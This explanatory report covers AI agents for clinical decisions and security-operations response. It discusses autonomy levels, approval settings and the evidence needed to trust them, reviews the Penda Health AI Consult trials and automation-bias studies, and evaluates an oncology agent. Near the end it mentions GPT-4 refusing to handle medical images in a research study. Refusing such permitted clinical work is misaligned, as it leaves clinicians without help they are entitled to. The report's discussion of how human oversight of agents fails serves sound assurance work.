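# AI agents for clinical decisions and cybersecurity response: how far they can be relied on and how to assure them

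## Clinical agents, security agents and the meaning of assurance

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, uses tools such as a records system or a firewall, and adapts to what it finds. Companies now offer agents to hospitals and to the teams that defend computer networks. In hospitals, agents summarise patient records, advise on treatment, prepare orders for drugs and tests and, in a few pilots, renew prescriptions. In security teams, they sort alerts, isolate machines that may be under attack and help install patches. A wrong action can injure a patient or stop a working system, and a missed case can do as much harm. The doctors and analysts responsible for checking the agents have little time to do so.

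Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together, lists the parts around the model: a goal (such as minimising server downtime), incoming information, tools, privileges over other systems, and metrics for judging the results. For medicine, Ardic (2026) lists an agent's main features as planning towards a goal, using tools and adjusting to intermediate results. Ardic treats memory as optional, and human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the agent. A program that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray is therefore AI but not an agent.

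An agent platform is the software that connects a model to tools, data, permissions and logs, so that people can build and run agents. Epic, a large American maker of electronic health records, has one called Agent Factory, which health organisations use to create their own agents. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epic added Connectors, which let agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum background* describes a kind of platform in which an agent's actions either go through or wait in a queue for approval. Somebody has to configure which actions wait, and that setting often has more effect than the choice of model on what an agent can break.

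### A clinical agent, step by step

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about the care of a particular patient (US law uses the term more narrowly, to help decide which software counts as a medical device). The older kind runs on fixed rules: if the patient takes one drug and the doctor orders another that clashes with it, show a warning. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, sketch what an agent would do instead for a patient newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, lower that risk and make bleeding more likely. The sketch is an illustration and describes no validated system. With an order added at the end, it runs like this:

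1. The agent reads the chart: diagnosis, current drugs, kidney function, any history of bleeding. Suppose the last kidney test is eight months old. The agent should flag the gap, and a clinician can order a new test before anything else happens.
2. It retrieves the current guideline and works out a stroke-risk score from heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, earlier strokes, vascular disease, age and sex.
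3. It checks the possible drugs against this patient's kidneys, bleeding risk and other medicines, and ranks them.
4. It shows the ranking to the clinician, with reasons. The clinician can accept it, change it or ignore it. Dinc and Ardic make approval mandatory before any treatment recommendation reaches the patient.
5. It drafts an order with drug, dose and follow-up tests, ready to sign.
6. The clinician signs, and the order goes to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist may still query it. With a different setting in the platform, the order would go without the signature.

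The later a clinician gets involved, the more of the earlier work they accept without checking. A clinician who sees only the finished order at step 5 may never learn about the old kidney test, although the right dose can depend on it.

### A security agent, step by step

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Monitoring software sends the team an alert when something looks wrong, but many alerts are harmless. Alert triage means deciding which alerts are real attacks and which the team can close. Containment means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account.

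In an invented case, the monitoring software on an accountant's laptop reports at 02:10 that a spreadsheet has started a program that is contacting an unfamiliar internet address. An agent picks up the alert and pulls the laptop's record of running programs, the accountant's recent logins and the network logs. It also searches for other machines that have contacted the same address. It decides what to check next based on what it finds, so when it sees a login from another country twenty minutes before the alert, it checks the accountant's mailbox. It then reaches a verdict of attack, false alarm or unclear. If the verdict is attack, it isolates the laptop by having its security software block all network traffic except the connection to the security team.

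An analyst could read the evidence before the agent reaches a verdict, approve the isolation before it happens, or reconnect the laptop afterwards. Weeks earlier, an engineer could have written a list of machines that the agent may never isolate. If the verdict is unclear, the agent should escalate the case to a person instead of deciding it.

Closing an alert is also an action, because once the agent has marked the 02:10 alert as a false alarm, nobody is looking at the laptop any more. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which a platform correlates data from across the network and passes the most important incidents to analysts for review. Over time the organisation grows confident in the platform's ability to suppress false positives, but no one in the scenario reviews what it suppresses.

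### What is in service and what is planned

Agents that take notes, search records and prepare orders are on the market in the United States. Oracle (2026) announced in August that its Clinical AI Agent could review charts, take dictation and suggest billing codes. The agent had begun creating orders automatically earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. Epic, which makes a rival records system, offers Ergo Visit, which prepares doctors for appointments and helps them plan care. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reported that it was live at only one health system, Ochsner Health, and with five other physicians. In October 2026 Utah announced three pilots in which AI renews prescriptions, prescribes for acne or draws up pelvic floor exercises, under clinician oversight that changes in phases,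 according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

Other clinical uses are still plans. Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*) and intends to link its software with outside agents (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, wants a developer to build an agent that gives specialist heart care around the clock, according to a workshop report by PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology. The report also covers AI that manages blood pressure drugs, as discussed at a meeting in November 2025. Most products on sale then either assisted clinicians or needed their approval, supervised autonomy was rare, and prescribing with no clinician oversight was hypothetical. Utah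 has since gone part of the way towards allowing this. Research lags behind the products. Ardic finds that most studies of clinical agents are technical validations, proofs of concept or conceptual frameworks, and that few follow agents through routine care.

The Australian Signals Directorate lists many possible uses of AI in security: triaging alerts, assembling logs into an account of an incident, ranking patches by urgency, proposing containment when a case is uncertain, and running several response plans at once during a large attack. The list does not show which of these are in use today. Agents for alert triage are already sold commercially, and the six agencies write that agentic systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It is harder to establish how much of any one product works, and the Australian agency advises buyers to ask vendors which parts are production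 grade and which are still planned.

Parts of the official advice also conflict. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude much of what the Directorate proposes for AI in cyber defence, since a security team's logs are sensitive and its response plans act on important systems.

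### Five levels of autonomy

The word "autonomous" is too coarse to describe these differences. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) proposes a five-level scale for clinical AI. The levels below come from that paper, but the examples and the application of the scale to security are this report's own.

| Level | In a clinic | In a security team |
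|---|---|---|
| A0, information | Summarises the chart | Puts the logs behind an alert into one timeline |
| A1, advice | Recommends an anticoagulant | Gives a verdict and recommends isolating the laptop |
| A2, execution a person confirms | Drafts an order that the clinician signs | Prepares the isolation command, which an analyst releases |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Renews certain prescriptions with no clinician approving each one | Isolates ordinary office laptops by itself, within written limits |
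| A4, adaptive management | Runs a patient's treatment for months and changes the plan as results arrive | Runs the response to a whole attack and changes its measures as the attack develops |

The level depends mainly on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the particular case. Liu and Liu mark one boundary between A1 and A2, where the agent begins to prepare actions that a computer can carry out, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for the specific case before release. They mark another between A2 and A3, where the agent may begin to act without anyone approving the case at the time.

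The step from A2 to A3 matters most because it removes the check between a mistake and its effect. At A2, someone looking at the particular patient or laptop can stop a wrong dose or verdict. At A3, the mistake takes effect at once. Retrospective review, in which a person checks actions afterwards, can get a laptop reconnected but comes too late for a patient who has swallowed a tablet. The evidence needed also changes. A2 requires evidence of how well the agent and its reviewer perform together, and a middling agent with an attentive reviewer may be acceptable. A3 requires evidence that the agent is good enough alone within its limits and that those limits hold. A4 would demand still more, but the Utah pilots are testing the move to A3 now.

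Others have drawn the same line. In PHTI's scheme for blood pressure drugs, a clinician must approve each change at level 2, while at level 3 the AI tells patients to change their dose and clinicians intervene only when a reading crosses a safety threshold. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a short guide for heads of security teams, separates AI that acts after approval from AI that acts within set limits. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), Utah's draft bill of 24 November 2026 distinguishes systems that wait for a licensed provider's decision from systems that act under an approved protocol before a provider reviews the action. Malatji's *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) uses three coarser levels (assisted, augmented and fully autonomous) and links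 them to the organisation's maturity, but nobody has yet tested the framework in live use.

The line between A2 and A3 depends on whether the approver actually reviews the evidence. An analyst who approves forty isolations an hour without opening it is nominally working at A2 but in practice at A3. Liu and Liu require *informed* authorisation, and Utah's draft would have the provider evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual". The guide for security leaders warns that approvers will trust the AI's proposals too readily, and recommends that someone recheck a sample of what they approve.

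A level applies to one task and one action in one workflow, so a product can have several. Oracle's agent summarises charts, which is A0, and suggests billing codes that a clinician confirms before submission, which is A2. In one of the Utah pilots, August AI's software renews existing prescriptions. Licensed prescribers review each refill before it reaches the patient in the first phase, and review refills afterwards in later phases. The software does the same job throughout, but the task moves from A2 to A3 because the workflow changes. The level can also differ between patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI handle a defined subset of pathology cases alone and support the clinician on the rest.

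The accountant's laptop shows how this applies in security. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for human approval of high-impact or state-changing actions, and would restrict autonomous actions to those that are narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. Isolating a laptop changes its state, which suggests A2, but it is also narrow and easy to undo, which suggests A3. Both readings are fair, so the choice depends on the workflow. An office laptop at two in the morning is a reasonable candidate for A3, but a laptop that runs a hospital scanner is a poor one, even though the command is identical. The joint guidance says that designers or operators must draw this line, rather than let the agent set its own level by judging which cases need approval.

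Liu and Liu expect A1 or A2 to remain the right level for some tasks, and they do not present moving up the scale as a goal for every hospital. A level describes how much authority an agent has and is not a certification. They leave open whether independent raters would assign the same level to the same system. They propose connecting an agent's authority to evidence through a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

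### Assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes the process of assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure when real attacks are rare. Suppose a security team receives 1,000 alerts in a day and ten are real attacks. An agent that closes every alert as harmless is 99% accurate but misses all ten attacks. The share of real attacks that the agent catches is a better measure, but it still only describes performance under test conditions. The Australian agency tells organisations to test in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, and to find out how work continues when the tool fails. Participants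 in PHTI's workshop similarly said that evidence in medicine should cover the whole workflow, including the devices and human oversight, and not just the model.

An AI system can comply with the law without being safe, and a safe system can still break the law. In the Utah pilots, the state has agreed not to enforce certain health care rules so that companies can try their systems. Those agreements make the pilots lawful, but the pilots are meant to find out whether the systems are safe.

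People can trust a system for bad reasons, so the UK government distinguishes trusted systems from trustworthy ones and presents assurance as a way to justify trust. For example, Oracle reports that its agent's note-taking has saved American physicians more than 400,000 hours. Doctors have good reason to like the product for that, but the time saved is not evidence of how good the orders it drafts are.

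Deciding whether an agent is "safe enough" also requires a baseline. PHTI's participants felt strongly that this should be the care patients now get, and pointed out that only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend. This comparison is fair to the agent, and it may be decisive for a patient who would otherwise see nobody. But it also sets the lowest standard where care is worst, so the choice of baseline needs to be justified.

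Professional and security bodies have begun to tie AI's authority to evidence. The American Medical Association's non-binding framework of October 2026 states that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). In cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature (GovTech Review, *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*).

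The same three questions therefore apply to every deployment, trial and incident in either sector: what was the agent allowed to do, who could stop it, and what evidence justified that arrangement? For the laptop at 02:10, the answers might be that the agent could isolate any machine in the company, that the analyst on call could reconnect a machine but not prevent its isolation, and that the evidence was a vendor's demonstration. That would be an A3 deployment without enough evidence for A3, even if the verdict on the accountant's laptop was right.

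## AI advice to clinicians: the trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, open day and night. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor in the room. In 2024 and 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, software that checks the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Two large studies followed. Unlike tests on written cases, they can show what clinicians do with AI advice when real patients are waiting and how those patients fare.

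AI Consult is at A1 on the autonomy scale because it gives advice and cannot order or prescribe anything. It is barely an agent, since each check is a single request to a language model with no tools and no plan. The trial is useful evidence because any agent at A1 or A2 depends on a clinician to use good advice and reject bad advice, and researchers at Penda could observe clinicians doing this.

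### How AI Consult works

The officer types into the electronic record as usual. When the officer leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines), the record system sends everything typed so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. It also sends instructions that include Penda's own procedures and a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer does not have to change anything.

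OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and very small red cells. AI Consult warned that the diagnosis left out the anaemia, and the officer added it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a common cold until a yellow warning flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri then listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. In both cases the clue was already in the record, and AI Consult cannot react to a symptom that nobody typed in.

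Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that it took several attempts to get the timing right. The first version ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The version used in the studies runs automatically, early enough that the officer can easily change the plan.

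### The 2025 quality improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched AI Consult on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits for errors. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

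Treatment errors were common with or without AI Consult, which the relative figures don't show. The tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Since this was a 13% relative reduction, it implies that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and about half of visits with it.

The panel saw only the records, however, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. An officer who examined a child's chest but did not record it would look worse than a colleague whom the software had reminded to do so. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such disagreement usually obscures a difference between groups rather than creating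 one, but it makes the 57% a rough figure. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The benefit also depended on getting clinicians to pay attention to the warnings. Penda ran AI Consult silently for the comparison group and logged the warnings those clinicians would have seen, so it could measure the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning unresolved. At the start the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 13% lower afterwards.

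Some of that improvement may be cosmetic, because an officer can sometimes clear a red warning by adding words to the record. But the share of visits whose first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. The visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly recover better than those in the other group. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and only about four in ten patients answered.

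### The randomised trial

The stronger test began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51) (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that patients were randomly assigned in groups, with each officer's patients forming one group. Randomising individual patients would have mixed the two conditions, because officers could apply what they had learned from the tool to patients they treated without it.

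The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

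Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of risks. The adjusted estimate is therefore a risk about 23% lower with AI Consult, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

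Patients did slightly worse with AI Consult in the raw counts but better after adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their table of patients by clinic shows a likely reason. The trial randomly assigned officers to work with or without the tool, and the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 585 saw one without. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401.

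If failures are more common at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the software, such as sicker patients, an uneven spread can turn the overall comparison round. In these invented figures, AI cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic Y | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 5,000 (1.2%) | 72 of 5,000 (1.4%) |

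The AI group looks worse overall only because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by giving each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate, then estimating whether patients did better with AI than that rate would predict. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model pulls each small clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

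The adjusted figure is the better estimate of what the tool did, but it is still poor evidence of a benefit, because its interval includes the possibility of no effect and its direction depends on the adjustment. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Listeners would be unlikely to guess from this that, before adjustment, the group with AI had eight more failures than the group without it.

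### Why rare outcomes need large trials

With 98% of patients avoiding treatment failure in either group, about 9,300 patients produced only 196 failures. The number of patients needed in each arm of a simple trial is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per arm. At that size, one would expect 216 failures in one arm and 162 in the other, a difference of 54, while chance alone typically moves the difference by about 19. The expected gap is then 2.8 times the noise, which is where the 1.96 and the 0.84 come from.

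Clustering further raises the number of patients needed. Patients of the same officer tend to receive similar care, so another patient of that officer adds less information than a patient of a new one. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 50% more patients to allow for this. With the same allowance, a trial to detect the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would need more than 32,000 patients, about three and a half times as many as they had.

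The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very ambitious target for software that only offers advice. A trial of this size would miss a real reduction of a quarter more often than not. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the software halves failures, but a modest benefit remains possible. Simulations suggested that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require an even larger trial, with more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

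Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm. A common rule of thumb is that when an event has not occurred in n patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in n. For 4,693 patients, that is about 1 in 1,600, which would mean about 250 serious harms a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Nobody has evidence of harm on that scale.

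### Better notes without clearly better health

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits, and those ratings showed a clear difference. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Agweyu and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence of better care.

Measures based on counts changed much less than those based on ratings. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI Consult and 79% without. Among adults they checked for high blood pressure, they newly diagnosed it in 4.7% with the tool and 5.5% without. The trial detected no difference in how often they diagnosed malnutrition in young children or referred them to a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents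 per patient, against 4 cents for running the model. Overall, AI Consult seems to have improved what officers wrote more than the care they gave.

Better clinical decisions may not measurably improve patients' health. Many patients in primary care recover whether or not the prescription was right. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, which a 14-day follow-up is too short to detect. Penda already audited its officers' work regularly, which left less room for improvement than at an average clinic. What patients do afterwards is also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care, since a patient given an unnecessary antibiotic may well be satisfied. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones.

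A hospital should therefore not treat better documentation as proof of better outcomes, or conclude from this trial that AI advice is useless. For common decisions with a known link to health, such as giving oxygen to a child with low oxygen levels, measuring how often clinicians make the right decision is more practical than waiting for enough deaths to compare, and it is stronger evidence than a rating of their notes.

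### A thousand red alerts

The trial's most informative result for human oversight comes from the expert panel's review of 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It was neutral about 40 and considered 42 (about 4%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response clinically justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

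At least 634 of those 716 unjustified responses were to advice that the panel considered safe, since it rated only 82 pieces of advice neutral or unsafe. Officers refused the advice outright only 232 times, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had done some or all of what the software suggested. For example, an officer might order the recommended test but still hand out the antibiotic that the warning had questioned.

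The panel worked only from records, so it could not see the patient or how busy the clinic was. Clinicians in the earlier study had complained that AI Consult recommended medicines they could not get locally, and that it advised against injections even when they had noted that the patient could keep nothing down. Some responses that looked unjustified to the panel were therefore probably sensible. But even if the panel was wrong about half of the responses it considered unjustified, officers still responded badly to more than a third of the most serious warnings.

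During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after AI Consult raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new assessment of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably or record who acknowledged them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version of the software generated warnings that clinicians could not see.

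Developers and hospitals often present the clinician's final say as the main protection against AI errors. At Penda it gave some protection because officers could refuse the unsafe 4% of advice, which would be a high rate for software that acted on its own. But it did nothing to make officers act on the other 92%. A safety claim that rests on "the clinician decides" therefore addresses unsafe advice but not the failure to act on sound advice, which was much more common in these clinics.

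Part of the explanation may be that experts distrust algorithms. Medical Economics describes research in which people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* article that raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes makes the combined result less accurate. The Penda trial cannot show whether this happened in its clinics, because no patients received care from the AI alone.

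Newer models probably give better advice than the GPT-4o of 2025, which would reduce the 4%. But better advice alone would not make officers act on more of it. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas coaching a few weeks earlier had halved the share of unresolved warnings.

### Accepting wrong advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake, automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct randomised test of this among physicians using a language model, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes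 to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The error-free group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with the flawed set. Using the tool was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

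The trial's comparison group received correct help on six cases, while the other group received it on only three. Some of the 14 points may reflect missing help rather than misplaced trust, and separating the two would have required a third group working without ChatGPT. The second group also saw errors in half of its recommendations, far more than a physician would see with a tool like AI Consult. Frequent errors might put people on their guard, so rare errors could have a larger or smaller effect.

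*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating them by recording each physician's answer before showing the AI's. Its system, CORA, is more like an agent than AI Consult is, because it searches medical literature, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if not. 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers with their sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

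The physicians rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at almost the same rate, a little over a third of the time. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched to the correct answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 (64.6%).

Physicians were more willing to follow CORA, whether or not it was right, when they thought at least one source supported its answer. They adopted correct advice in 76.9% of these cases, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice in only 34.8% (8 of 23 cases), compared with 92% (23 of 25) otherwise. These numbers are small, and nobody randomised the sources, so physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a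 list of references will let clinicians catch an agent's mistakes.

Experience seems to help, but it is unclear how much. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which practising physicians kept their accuracy when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. But in an older mammogram study, recounted in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when they saw wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The share of scans they rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, compared with a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists.

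There is less evidence from live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, but could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had received its reports from those of physicians who had not. This is evidence against blind copying, but the notes would also look similar if the physicians had ignored the reports.

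A physician who approves everything and one who carefully checks a very good AI will both agree with it nearly all the time, so a simple agreement rate cannot distinguish between them. The same is true of prescribers who review AI refills and analysts who review security alerts. Measuring oversight requires knowing which advice was right and counting the two kinds of mistake separately, as Chanda and colleagues did.

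Better displays may reduce the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one on 72 physicians with AI training, again using six cases with errors planted in three recommendations. One group saw only ChatGPT's advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light calculated from the ratings of three different language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the lights depend on the other models detecting the error. If they all share ChatGPT's mistake, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing, much as an apparently supportive source did for CORA.

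## Testing clinical agents before they reach patients

The Penda trial followed thousands of patients for months to test software that could only give advice. Developers of clinical agents usually begin with faster tests that put nobody at risk, using invented patients, copies of old records and written dilemmas. These tests can include situations that nobody could ethically create on a ward, such as a senior doctor ordering something dangerous. A bad result is often enough to reject an agent, but the value of a good result depends on how closely the test resembles the hospital and on whether the agent's failures are scattered or fall on the same kinds of patient.

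### An oncology agent with specialist tools

A specialist who plans cancer treatment has to combine scans, tissue slides, genetic results and guidelines. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, tools for each of these:

- MedSAM, a program that outlines a tumour on a scan so that the agent can measure it
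- a version of GPT-4 that writes reports on CT and MRI images
- image classifiers that predict from a tissue slide whether the tumour has certain genetic features that affect the choice of drug (mutations in the KRAS and BRAF genes, and microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair)
- OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations, along with PubMed, Google and a calculator
- a searchable collection of about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents

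The agent reads the case and decides which tools to call, and it can pass one tool's result to another. It then searches the document collection and writes an answer with citations. For one simulated patient, it outlined the tumour on two scans from different dates and used the calculator to compare the areas, finding that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, a slide classifier confirmed a suspected BRAF mutation, and the agent looked up how to treat it in OncoKB. The agent ordered nothing, so it was at A1 on the autonomy scale.

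The test used 20 simulated patients, mainly with cancers of the digestive system. The researchers listed 109 points that complete answers would contain. The agent covered 95 of them (87.2%), while GPT-4 without the tools covered 30.3%. These figures measure completeness, although Ferber and colleagues describe the difference as an improvement in decision-making accuracy. GPT-4 alone also couldn't read the scans and slides, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of having a patient's test results. No oncologists answered the same cases, so the study cannot show whether the agent performs as well as an oncologist.

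Four medical experts also graded the agent's work in detail:

| What the experts checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessary tool calls that the agent made successfully | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Wrong but not harmful statements | 16 of 245 (6.5%) |
| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Citations that matched the statement they supported | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |

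The 2.4% harm rate is per statement, and the agent made about 12 statements per patient. If the six harmful statements fell in six different answers, they affected 30% of the patients. The eight missing tool calls also matter, even though they are few, because an answer that omits a measurement can look as complete as one that includes it. About a quarter of the citations did not support the text, which is a concern because the dermatology physicians readily followed CORA when a source seemed to back it up.

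The test was also easier than clinical practice. An experienced radiologist chose a single representative slice from the hospital's own scans, and each patient's history fitted on about a page. When GPT-4 refused to handle the medical images, the researchers discarded the run and started again, so the results leave out these refusals, which would matter to a doctor waiting for an answer.

Ferber and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* similarly concludes that it demonstrates technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness. According to *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), researchers still evaluate treatment-planning agents mostly in simulations or on past cases.

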